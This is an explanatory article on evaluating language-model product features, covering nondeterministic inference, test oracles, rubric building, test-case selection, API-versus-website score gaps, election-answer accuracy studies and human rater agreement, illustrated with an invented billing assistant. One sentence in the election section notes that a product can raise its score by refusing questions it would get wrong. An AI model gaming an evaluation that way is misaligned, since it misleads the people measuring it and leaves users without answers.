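# Evaluating language-model features: how it differs from software testing, what users expect, and what A/B tests miss

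## How testing a language-model feature departs from testing software

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, one piece at a time. A language-model feature is a use of such a model in a company's product, such as answering customers' questions, summarising documents or writing code. Evaluating a feature means finding out how good its answers are and whether a change has made them better or worse. Teams change features often, for example by rewording the prompt (the instructions sent to the model along with the user's question), switching to a newer model, or altering the documents the model receives.

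Much of how software engineers test for bad changes also applies to language-model features. However, OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, calls traditional testing methods insufficient here because a model sometimes produces different output from the same input. This variation does make testing harder, but judging whether an answer is good is arguably the larger difficulty. Engineers can remove much of the variation if they accept the trade-offs, but they would still have to make that judgment.

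An invented example is a billing assistant on a subscription company's website. Customers ask it why a charge appeared, how to change a card, or whether they can cancel and get a refund. A language model writes the replies using the customer's account record and the company's written policies.

### What a unit test takes for granted

The smallest ordinary software test is a unit test, which checks one small part of a program. *Oracle Testing* (2020), an essay from the programming newsletter Computer Things, gives about the simplest example possible: `assert mult(2,3) == 6`. The test runs the multiplication function on a fixed input and passes if the output matches an expected value.

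This works because of three things that the test's writer can take for granted. There is a specification, since everyone agrees what multiplication should do. There is an oracle, the testers' word for whatever decides whether an output is correct, which here is the number 6. And the behaviour is repeatable. *De-Flake Your Tests*, a Google paper by Ziftci and Cavalcanti, lists repeatability among the key assumptions behind regression tests, which engineers rerun after a change to see whether it has broken anything. On unchanged code, such a test should always pass or always fail.

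Suppose a customer writes to the invented billing assistant: "I cancelled on the 3rd, so why did you charge me on the 5th?" The company's written refund policy determines part of what a correct reply must contain, but not how long the reply should be or whether it should mention a refund the customer hasn't asked for. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* gives a starker example, a tool that writes a motto and picks a colour palette for a company, where no single motto is the correct one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that two engineers can read the same specification and still come away with different ideas of how the system should handle unusual cases.

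Without a full specification, the oracle is in trouble too. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a predicate, a yes-or-no function, that determines whether a system's behaviour is acceptable. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. Their survey sorts the solutions by where the oracle comes from:

- a formal specification of the intended behaviour;
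- some other artefact, such as the program's documentation or its previous version;
- the plain fact that some events, such as a crash, are almost always faults;
- a person, when nothing automatic is available.

For the billing assistant, a crash or an empty reply is easy to catch, but checking for these reveals little about the quality of the other replies. Comparing new replies with the previous version's doesn't work well either, because a new reply can differ from the old one in nearly every word and be just as good. So a person, or something that imitates a person's judgement, has to assess the replies. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, attributes the difficulty to four properties of language models: open-ended outputs, several valid responses to one input, high sensitivity to context, and non-determinism. Together, these properties mean that even human graders may disagree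 about what counts as correct.

An oracle can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program has passed, from a false alarm, where the tester believes that a sound program has failed. Anthropic describes what amounts to a false alarm in a test about booking a flight. The test recorded a failure when Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen.

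Even when the task is narrow, a language model's accuracy can depend on how its answers are counted. Thoughtworks' *LLM benchmarks, evals and tests* gives the example of a model that has to label 100 emails "Spam" or "Not Spam". A conventional classifier can return only those two labels, but a language model can also return others, such as "Promotional". In the example, the model labels 80 emails correctly and gives eight a label outside the two allowed. Its accuracy is 80% if those eight count as errors and 87% if they are excluded. Someone has to choose between the two figures based on what the feature is for.

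### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the developer can usually set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

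Suppose the billing assistant has written "Your refund will arrive within" and has only three possible next tokens: "five" with a score of 2, "seven" with 1 and "thirty" with −1. (The assistant and the scores are invented.) At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. At 0.5, they are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "five" approaches 100%. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. This is called greedy decoding.

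Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers vary less, but it doesn't make the most probable answer correct. If a model usually gives a company's rule as "five" days and sometimes as "thirty", a low temperature makes "thirty" rarer and "five" nearly certain. This reduces errors if the rule is five days, but makes a wrong answer nearly certain if the rule is thirty.

Even greedy decoding, which should give the same text each time, often gives different text because of how computers add. They keep a limited number of digits, so rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how this affects the text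 users receive. In one of its demonstrations, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different totals.

Rounding does not explain why the order of addition would change from one run to the next. Horace He argues that parallel processing on graphics processors does not explain it either. These processors run thousands of calculations at once, and a common explanation is that they add the results in whatever order the calculations finish. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a processor, gave results identical to the last bit, and the calculations a language model needs to produce text typically do not depend on which part finishes first.

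A server handles requests from many users in groups, called batches, and the result of a request can depend on the size of its batch. When a batch is large, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines the partial totals at the end. This changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the sum. The server would produce exactly the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but users can't control what other people send at the same time, so they see results vary for no visible reason.

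Most of these differences are harmless. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the highest-scoring token usually stays highest. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical change can reverse their order, and the rest of the text can then diverge because each later token depends on the ones before it.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

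Queens is part of New York City, so both wordings are correct, but a test that compared the text with a stored answer would have raised eight false alarms over this difference alone. If the runs were independent, a developer who tried the prompt ten times would have had about a 92% chance of never seeing the rarer wording. The figure of 80 texts comes from one prompt on one model, so it does not carry over to other features.

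When the company replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but generation was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, built on this work to add a deterministic mode. Teams that run their own servers can therefore get repeatable output if they accept the slowdown, but teams that rent a model over the internet depend on what the provider offers. A fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws) is not a substitute. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling, and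 that numerical differences have to be fixed in the serving system. As late as November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) described people relying on greedy decoding as if it were reproducible, and cited evidence that final answers and generated code vary as well as wording.

Repeatability lets an engineer reproduce a bad answer and find its cause. It is less useful for judging quality, because customers word the same question differently. Terragni calls model behaviour extraordinarily sensitive to phrasing, so a stable reply to "Why did you charge me twice?" is weak evidence of how well the model will answer "there are 2 payments on my card??". Even if a billing assistant were deterministic, someone would still have to judge its replies to both.

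### What software testing already knew

Software engineers were partly prepared for these problems. The term "test oracle" dates from 1978, and in 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker was already writing about "non-testable programs", for which nobody can practically say what the right output is. The obvious example is a program written to find an unknown answer. Barr and colleagues counted 694 publications on test oracles and related subjects between 1978 and 2012, but only 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle at all, which is roughly the situation with the billing assistant's harder questions. Testers also developed partial remedies, such as metamorphic tests, which check whether outputs for related inputs compare as they should.

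Personalised products raised similar problems before language models did. In its guide to testing generative AI applications, the AI Alliance relays Adrian Cockcroft's recollection of Netflix around 2008. The catalogue kept changing and every viewer saw different recommendations, so the company had to develop new tools and practices for its test engineers.

Software testing has long had unrepeatable results too. A flaky test both passes and fails on the same code. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test, so an engineer who saw a new failure had good reason to suspect the test before the code. Micco admits that people ignored some real failures as a result. Finding all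 the flaky tests also takes many reruns. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes an earlier study that ran 811 tests 10,000 times each. Ten reruns would have exposed about 26% of the flaky ones, and 1,000 reruns only about 67%.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares the varying behaviour of language-model systems with flaky tests. The comparison holds up to a point, but the two call for different responses. Engineers usually treat flakiness as noise that hides the real state of the code, whereas variation in a language-model feature is part of what customers get. Google let engineers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Suppose the invented billing assistant gets a certain refund question wrong in 30% of its replies. If runs are independent,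 a test under Google's rule would report a failure only 2.7% of the time, even though three in ten customers who asked that question would get a wrong answer.

The code around the model still needs ordinary tests. The billing assistant has to fetch the right customer's record, find the current refund policy, and hand the conversation to a member of staff on request. Each of these steps has a definite right result. Thoughtworks advises teams to treat the model as a box that takes in text and returns text, and to test the parts on either side of it separately. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) shows one way to do this. Engineers replace the model with a mock, which returns a prepared reply, and then check that the rest of the system does what it should. The paper supports this method with case studies and no quantitative comparison, but the logic is sound. If a mock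 reply says "transfer to staff" and no transfer happens, the fault is in the code, and changing the prompt won't fix it. Because the mock replaces the model, such a test cannot find false sentences that the real model would have written.

### From a verdict to an estimated rate

Because both the questions and the model's replies vary, the answer to "Does the billing assistant answer refund questions correctly?" is a rate rather than a yes or no. Huo and colleagues write that correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued". Anthropic notes that each question in a test has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another, so a question that passed in one run may fail in the next.

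People in machine learning have long scored spam filters by their accuracy, which is a rate, but rates are new as the main result of a software team's tests. A team can still turn a rate into a pass or a fail, as Thoughtworks recommends, by setting a threshold and failing any version that falls below it. The team can only estimate the rate, with a margin of error, because it grades a limited number of answers.

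Grading adds a second uncertainty. Barr and colleagues allow for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no when the tester cannot be sure that an output is acceptable. In conventional software, the tester is usually unsure about a fixed output. The billing assistant's output may change on the next attempt, and two competent people may grade the same output differently. Running more attempts reduces the uncertainty caused by changing outputs, but it doesn't resolve disagreement between graders.

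An eval is a repeatable test that runs a model feature on chosen cases and scores the outputs. A case is one input, with whatever context the feature would receive in real use, such as the customer's account record. (Anthropic calls a case a "task" and each attempt at one a "trial".) The scoring usually follows a rubric, a set of written criteria for grading an output. A rater is a person who grades outputs for an eval, unlike a user, who wants an answer and has no duty to judge it. An LLM judge is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to grade another model's outputs. The pass rate is the share of graded outputs that meet the rubric.

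In an offline eval, the team gives the version under test stored or made-up questions and grades its answers, without exposing any users to it. This lets the team examine what the answers say, but only for the cases somebody chose to include. An A/B test is an online experiment that randomly assigns real users to two versions of a feature and compares their behaviour, such as how many return with the same question. It covers whatever users ask, but it measures only what they do, so it can miss a false answer if the customer believes it and does nothing unusual.

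The invented billing assistant gives 100,000 answers a week. Its team has built a candidate to replace the current version. Some bad answers are ordinary failures, which cost the customer little: the reply is vague, say, and the customer has to ask again. Others are serious failures, rare wrong answers that cost the customer a great deal. Here that means stating a false refund or cancellation rule, so that someone misses a deadline or keeps paying for a subscription they believe they have ended. These are the true rates, which nobody at the company knows:

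| Invented billing assistant | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 90% (90,000 a week) | 92% (92,000 a week) |
| Ordinary failures | 9.6% (9,600 a week) | 7.2% (7,200 a week) |
| Serious failures | 0.4% (400 a week) | 0.8% (800 a week) |

Each week, the candidate would produce 2,000 more good answers and 2,400 fewer ordinary failures, but it would also tell 400 more customers something false about their money. A team that looked only at the share of good answers would release it.

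## Deciding what counts as a good answer and choosing the test cases

To notice those 400 extra customers, the team needs a rubric that distinguishes a false refund rule from a vague reply, and test cases in which the candidate could state a false rule. Reading some replies before settling on a rubric is safer than writing one from what the team imagines could go wrong.

### From notes on replies to a rubric

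Someone who knows the product reads real replies and writes a short note on whatever is wrong with each. They then group the notes into failure types and count how often each type occurs. The types that matter become rubric items, each with an example that passes and one that fails.

The table below applies this to ten replies from the invented billing assistant. Under the company's policy, also invented, customers have 14 days after a charge to ask for a refund, and a cancelled plan runs until the end of the month already paid for. At the true rates given earlier, ten random replies would include one bad reply on average, so the team chose replies to customers who contacted the company again within a month.

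| | Customer's question (invented) | Assistant's reply, in brief | Reader's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why did you charge me after I cancelled? | Plans renew every month | Ignores the cancellation in the customer's record |
| 2 | Can I still get a refund? | Yes, within 30 days of the charge | The policy says 14 days |
| 3 | How do I change my card? | Gives the right steps | Fine |
| 4 | What is this $12 charge? | Names the plan and adds that a refund is possible until the 19th | Nobody asked about refunds |
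| 5 | Why are there two payments? | Lists common causes of double payments | The record shows two plans |
| 6 | How do I cancel? | Praises the plan for three paragraphs, then gives the right steps | Answer buried |
| 7 | Where is my refund? | Refunds take five days | The record shows that the company paid it on Monday |
| 8 | Does deleting the app cancel my plan? | Yes | It doesn't, and the customer will go on paying |
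| 9 | If I cancel today, do I lose access? | Not until the paid month ends | Fine |
| 10 | What is the charge on the 2nd? | Names the plan | Correct, but the customer asked for a refund three weeks later, too late |

Replies 1, 5 and 7 give general information when the customer's record holds the actual answer. Replies 2 and 8 state a false rule. Reply 6 makes the answer hard to find, and reply 10 leaves out a deadline the customer needed. After reading reply 10, the reader withdrew the complaint about reply 4 because its mention of the refund date now seemed useful. That leaves three replies with nothing wrong.

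Counting how often a prompt fails keeps evaluators from judging it by one memorable failure. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people new to writing prompts generalised from single failures and threw out prompts that might have been good.

The false rules are less common than the ignored records but matter more, because a customer who believes reply 8 keeps paying, while one who gets a general explanation can ask again. The team also has to check that the code fetched those records before it blames the model for ignoring them.

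The team might then write these three items, leaving buried answers for later:

| Rubric item (invented) | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund or cancellation rule in the reply matches the current policy | "You can ask for a refund for 14 days after the charge." | "You can ask for a refund for 30 days after the charge." |
| If the customer's record answers the question, the reply uses it | "You have two plans, so you made two payments." | "Double payments can have several causes." |
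| If the customer asks about a charge that is still refundable, the reply gives the last day for requesting a refund | "That is your monthly plan. You can ask for a refund until the 19th." | "That is your monthly plan." |

The examples matter because "uses the record" is vague to anyone who hasn't read the ten replies. Even with them, raters may disagree about borderline cases. A reply meets the rubric if it passes every item that applies. The team should also keep the results for each item, because the overall pass rate could rise even though the candidate's replies contain more false rules.

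A team can also start with general requirements and break them into specific ones. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) does this with "accurate" for a chatbot that answers from documents: the documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the documents, and the chatbot declines to answer when the documents are insufficient. The billing team could have written its item on rules this way without reading any replies, but it would have been much less likely to think of the item about refund dates.

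### Criteria that change during grading

The reader's change of mind about reply 4 is an example of what Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what those criteria are.

The researchers observed this while studying EvalGen, their tool for helping developers write evals. A language model suggests criteria, the developer edits them and grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picks the automatic checks that agree best with those grades. Nine practitioners who used language models in real products tried it on a task adapted from a real one. They could start by writing criteria or by grading a few outputs. Even those who graded first kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and participants sometimes went back to change earlier grades. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs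 people had seen, which would make them impossible to write in advance.

A study of nine people working on one task can't show how common criteria drift is or how much it changes scores. Still, its finding is consistent with Anthropic's flight-booking test, in which the model found a better solution that the test's designers had not foreseen.

Drift can also make a rubric worse. The billing team learned something about what customers need from reply 10, but someone who reads fifty replies with the answer buried may get used to it. The team can guard against this by setting some criteria before anyone starts reading. The refund period is 14 days whatever the assistant writes, while criteria about length, tone and unrequested information have more reason to change. When those criteria change, the team has to regrade the earlier replies. Otherwise, adding the item about refund dates between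 two evals could lower the pass rate even if the assistant hasn't changed.

### Why the cases should come from the feature's own task

Commey's experiment gives teams a reason to be wary of general test sets and of prompt advice that is supposed to help everywhere, though using either could save some of this work. It tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 cases each. The models had to extract data from text and return it in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read; answer questions from supplied documents and cite them; and follow instructions, such as limits on length.

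Each model attempted every case once, at temperature zero, under each of five prompts:

- a baseline written for the task;
- the baseline plus a short wrapper about following instructions;
- the baseline plus generic rules, added to the user's message;
- the baseline plus a full "improved" system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message;
- the baseline plus general guidance that Commey worded to avoid conflict with the task's own requirements.

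A case passed only if the output met every automatic check for it.

| Cases passed, out of 30 | Baseline | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, data extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, document questions | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, data extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
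| Qwen 2.5, document questions | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

With the generic rules, Qwen's total across the three tasks fell only slightly, from 50 cases out of 90 to 48, but its score on data extraction rose from 4 to 22 and its score on document questions fell from 26 to 9. The full prompt is more dangerous because it raised the total to 65 while the score on document questions fell to 16. The billing assistant answers from documents, yet a team that tested such a prompt on a general mixture of tasks would have taken it for a clear improvement.

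The experiment has limits, most of which Commey points out. The checks on document questions looked for citation marks and expected words, so some of the 17 cases that Qwen lost may have failed because of missing citations, not false answers. Extraction improved so much partly because the baseline was so bare that the models often wrapped their JSON in explanations. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 is too small to rely on. Commey also wrote the tasks, prompts and checks alone, and larger models may react differently. The practical advice to test every prompt change on the task it is meant for still holds.

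### What the choice of cases does to the score

A random sample of real traffic gives a pass rate that estimates how often users get a good answer, at least in the period the sample comes from, but it includes few examples of rare topics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations in the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. At those rates, a random sample of 10,000 US conversations would contain about 51 on elections or voting and one request for voting advice. The date of the sample also affects how often a topic appears. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting was above 5% on Election Day.

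The billing team has the same difficulty, because 200 random replies from its candidate would contain fewer than two serious failures on average. Teams therefore deliberately add hard cases. Commey's suggestions include ambiguous questions, requests the feature should refuse, very long inputs and attempts to override its instructions. For a test set that teams run after every change, Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases that cover known kinds of failure.

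The pass rate on hard cases is useful for comparing two versions, because both are tested on the same cases, but it is not an estimate of what users experience. Two of the ten invented replies above (20%) stated a false rule, compared with a true rate of 0.4%.

A team can correct for this if it knows how common each kind of question is. Suppose questions about refund and cancellation rules make up 10% of the invented assistant's traffic, and the team tests 100 of them along with 100 others. The assistant passes 72% of the questions about rules and 92% of the rest. The plain average is 82%. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives

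$$0.1 \times 72\% + 0.9 \times 92\% = 90\%,$$

which is the rate customers actually get.

Single questions are the easiest test cases to store and rerun, but they mostly measure first replies, and customers hold conversations. If 90% of the billing assistant's replies were good and failures were independent, about 66% of conversations with four replies would have no bad ones. Failures probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would make the real figure higher, but the team would have to grade whole conversations to find out. Some faults, such as a reply that contradicts an earlier one, can appear only in conversations with more than one reply.

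In a stored conversation, the customer's second message responds to the old version's first reply, so it may make no sense if the new version replies differently. The team can keep the stored history and grade only the next reply, but this measures how well the new version continues the old one's conversations. Alternatively, a person or another model can play the customer. This produces a complete conversation, but the score depends on how realistically they play the part.

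Questions from real customers include misspellings and leave out details, as future questions will. However, they cover only what customers have already asked, and the team has to remove personal information before storing them. Synthetic cases, which staff write or a program generates, can test a refund rule that takes effect next month, but a high score on them may only mean that the assistant can handle the customers their writer imagined. Commey's sets began with 15 or 20 handwritten cases per task and grew to 30 using templates. Commey warns that such additions can't replace a sample of real use.

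A team that keeps changing the prompt until its test cases pass will end up with a prompt that suits those cases, wherever they came from. If the billing team pasted the right answers to its ten questions into the prompt, the assistant would probably pass all ten and might be no better on an eleventh. So the team should hold out some cases that nobody looks at while changing the feature. The score on the other cases measures how well the team has fixed known faults, and the held-out score estimates how well those fixes carry over to new questions of the same kind.

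This works only if the held-out cases are new, so questions from the same template should all go on the same side of the split. Held-out cases also become less useful even before customers' questions change, because a team that repeatedly picks the version with the best held-out score is slowly tuning the feature to those cases.

### Testing the product as users receive it

A team also has to decide whether to send its test cases straight to the model through the API, the interface that other programs use, or through the finished product, which may add hidden instructions, web search, filters or a memory of earlier conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) says the API appeals to researchers because studying chat products directly is difficult and costly. Most evaluations of chatbots' health advice use the API, according to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026). But ChatGPT has a separate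 health service with its own model training, which switches on when someone asks a personal health question and can draw on their medical records. Researchers can imitate some of a product's settings through the API, but they can't fully reproduce the whole product.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how results differ between the API and the chat websites. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine public test sets to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They submitted each prompt through both routes within seconds and ran it five times, always in a fresh chat. They turned off personalisation and, where they could, search and other tools.

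API scores overstated accuracy on the website by 3.4 percentage points on average, and the API's answers were more consistent from run to run. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The researchers tried adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to their API requests and changing settings such as temperature, but neither reliably closed the gap. Companies generally don't disclose exactly which model answers on the website, so a different model may account for part of the gap.

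The billing team can avoid this problem because it controls the whole product. It can send its cases through the assistant's chat window, using test accounts whose records match the cases. Outsiders don't have that control, so the error rates they measure should be interpreted carefully, as a test of election answers shows.

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports on a test of seven AI products that the nonprofit commissioned before the US midterm elections. The testers copied popular questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered the candidates in 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or got a stated fact wrong. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared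 with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

The wording of these questions comes from real searches, but people may explain their situation more fully to a chatbot. The extra detail could matter a good deal because, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out, voting rules and polling places vary by state, county and precinct. A question that omits the voter's location may therefore have no single right answer.

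The error rate also depends on what counts as a failure. A smaller share of the voting-logistics answers, 5.9%, could have misled a voter into something like missing a deadline. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. That rate includes incomplete answers, so it isn't comparable with one that counts only wrong or outdated facts. Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. If they leave them out, a product can raise its score by refusing the questions it would get wrong. In Innovating for the Public Good's test, 32% of the Spanish voting answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

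Whether the testers used the API or the products' own websites and apps may also have affected the results. In its October announcement, the nonprofit named the products but didn't say which of these the testers used, and it promised the full methodology in a later report.

Wang and colleagues' average gap doesn't show how large any such effect is, because they tried to keep search out of their comparison. For voting questions, search and other additions may be why the answers differ. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), for example, that ChatGPT would display information from a partner, Democracy Works, when people in the US asked about registration or voting locations. A better test would ask the same questions through both channels at the same time, leave all such features on in the product, and grade every answer by the same rubric.

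## Measuring quality with human raters

Once a team has a rubric and test cases, it can ask people to grade the answers. The form of the grades partly determines what the team learns. Suppose a customer asks the invented billing assistant for a refund three weeks after a charge. The policy allows 14 days, so the correct answer is no. Reply A incorrectly says yes, on the grounds that customers have 30 days. Reply B gives the same answer after three paragraphs praising the plan.

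| Format | Result for the two invented replies | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Both fail | Whether a version meets a set standard |
| Graded scale, 0 to 6 | A gets 2, B gets 1 | How several versions compare, including small improvements |
| Choice between two answers | A wins | Which of two versions raters prefer |
| Marking each error with a severity | A has one serious error; B has the same one and a minor one | What to fix, and whether the remaining errors are tolerable |

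Asking raters to choose the better of two answers cannot show that both are bad. The preferred reply to a customer may still promise a refund that the company won't give. Adding a "both are bad" option helps, but it also asks raters for a pass or fail judgment. Pairwise comparison suits qualities that are easier to compare than to define, such as which of two company mottos is better.

Graded scales have a different weakness. An average of 4 out of 6 could mean that every reply deserves a 4, or that two thirds are perfect and the rest are worthless.

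Marking errors takes more work but keeps the most information. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used this format to grade machine translation. Professional translators highlighted each error and labelled its type and severity. The penalty was usually 5 points for a major error and 1 point for a minor one, with none for a purely subjective objection. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart.

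That reason is statistical, but a billing company needs a different reason for its choice of weight, because the weight can determine which version looks better. Using the true rates given earlier for the invented assistant, count each ordinary failure as 1 point and each serious failure as 5. Per 100 replies, the current version gets 9.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 11.6 points and the candidate gets 7.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 11.2, so the candidate looks slightly better. If a serious failure counts as 10, the scores are 13.6 and 15.2, and the current version looks better. The two versions tie at a weight of 6. The team should base the weight on what a false refund rule costs a customer, and report the number of serious failures separately so that readers don't have to rely on the weight.

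### Agreement beyond chance

Before relying on any of these grades, the team can have two people grade the same replies separately. Here are invented results for 200 replies:

| | Rater 2 passes | Rater 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 passes | 170 | 10 |
| Rater 1 fails | 10 | 10 |

The raters agree on 180 of the 200 replies, or 90%. But each of them passes 180 replies, and two people who passed 90% of replies at random would also agree most of the time. They would both pass a reply 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters have filled:

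$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two raters actually agreed (90%), and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance (82%). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

The failed replies show why 0.44 describes the raters' agreement better than 90%. Each rater failed 20 replies, and the other rater confirmed only half of them. The pass rate would not reveal this, because both raters passed 90% of the replies. An engineer would notice the problem after starting to fix the failed replies and finding that a colleague thought half of them were fine.

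Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the raters had both passed 90 replies, both failed 90 and split on 20 as before, they would still agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. Kappas from an easy test set and a hard one are therefore not directly comparable. A high kappa on random replies also doesn't show that raters can recognise serious failures, because so few of the replies contain one. The team can test this by adding some replies with known false rules.

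The research below uses two related measures. Weighted kappa is for graded scales and treats a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing grades, and its values of 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for kappa.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. The team can detect it by repeating a few replies without telling the raters and checking whether they contradict themselves. Shorter sessions may help, and so may replacing a rater who keeps slipping. Attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading properly will get right, are a common safeguard, but they don't guarantee agreement. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, had 468 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) grade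 900 answers. Despite attention checks, the average agreement between one worker and the mean of the others was an alpha of only 0.32. The researchers reviewed cases where the workers disagreed with a model's grades and usually sided with the model, perhaps because the workers knew too little or spent too little time.

Even careful raters disagree when a rubric is vague. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts graded 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, had a median of 0.58 across 21 questions. It was 0.77 for how much practical advice the supporter gave, but 0.29 for whether the response communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings. Raters can see advice in the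 text, but to judge whether a response communicated understanding, they may have to guess what the writer meant and how the reader felt.

The remedy is to rewrite the item so that it describes something a rater can find in the response. "Gives the last day for requesting a refund" should produce more agreement than "is helpful". Longer instructions may not work. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which detailed guidelines didn't make crowd workers more reliable, because the workers tended not to read them. Raters also need context. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) argues that people who grade isolated sentences can't detect errors that are apparent only from the surrounding text. Likewise, someone rating a billing assistant can't tell that it ignored the customer's record without seeing that record.

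Two raters can read a reply carefully, understand the rubric the same way and still disagree, for example about whether an apology is courteous or grovelling. The company then has to decide what it wants, or accept that customers differ and record both views. Training the raters until they agree would raise kappa without changing how customers react.

Raters can also differ in strictness, even when they are trained professionals. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, the strictest of six translators gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment (roughly a sentence), and the most lenient gave 3.50. The best and worst machine systems averaged 5.03 and 5.85, a much smaller gap. The raters graded different documents, which may explain part of the difference in their scores. Still, a team that gave one version to a strict rater and the other to a lenient one could easily pick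 the wrong winner. Freitag and colleagues recommend grading the same material for each system and, where possible, having the same person grade every system's version of a passage.

### When averaging hides a minority view

Averaging several raters' grades reduces the effect of random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but it works badly when a minority of raters has noticed something the others haven't.

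Suppose ten people grade a reply that tells a customer to phone the billing line about a disputed charge. Eight pass it. The other two are deaf and fail it because it gives them no way to dispute the charge. The reply's average is 80%, the same as if two raters had failed it because they misread it. Only the individual grades and the reasons for them can distinguish the two cases. A panel of three might not have included a deaf person. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators, and extends the argument to disagreement among experts.

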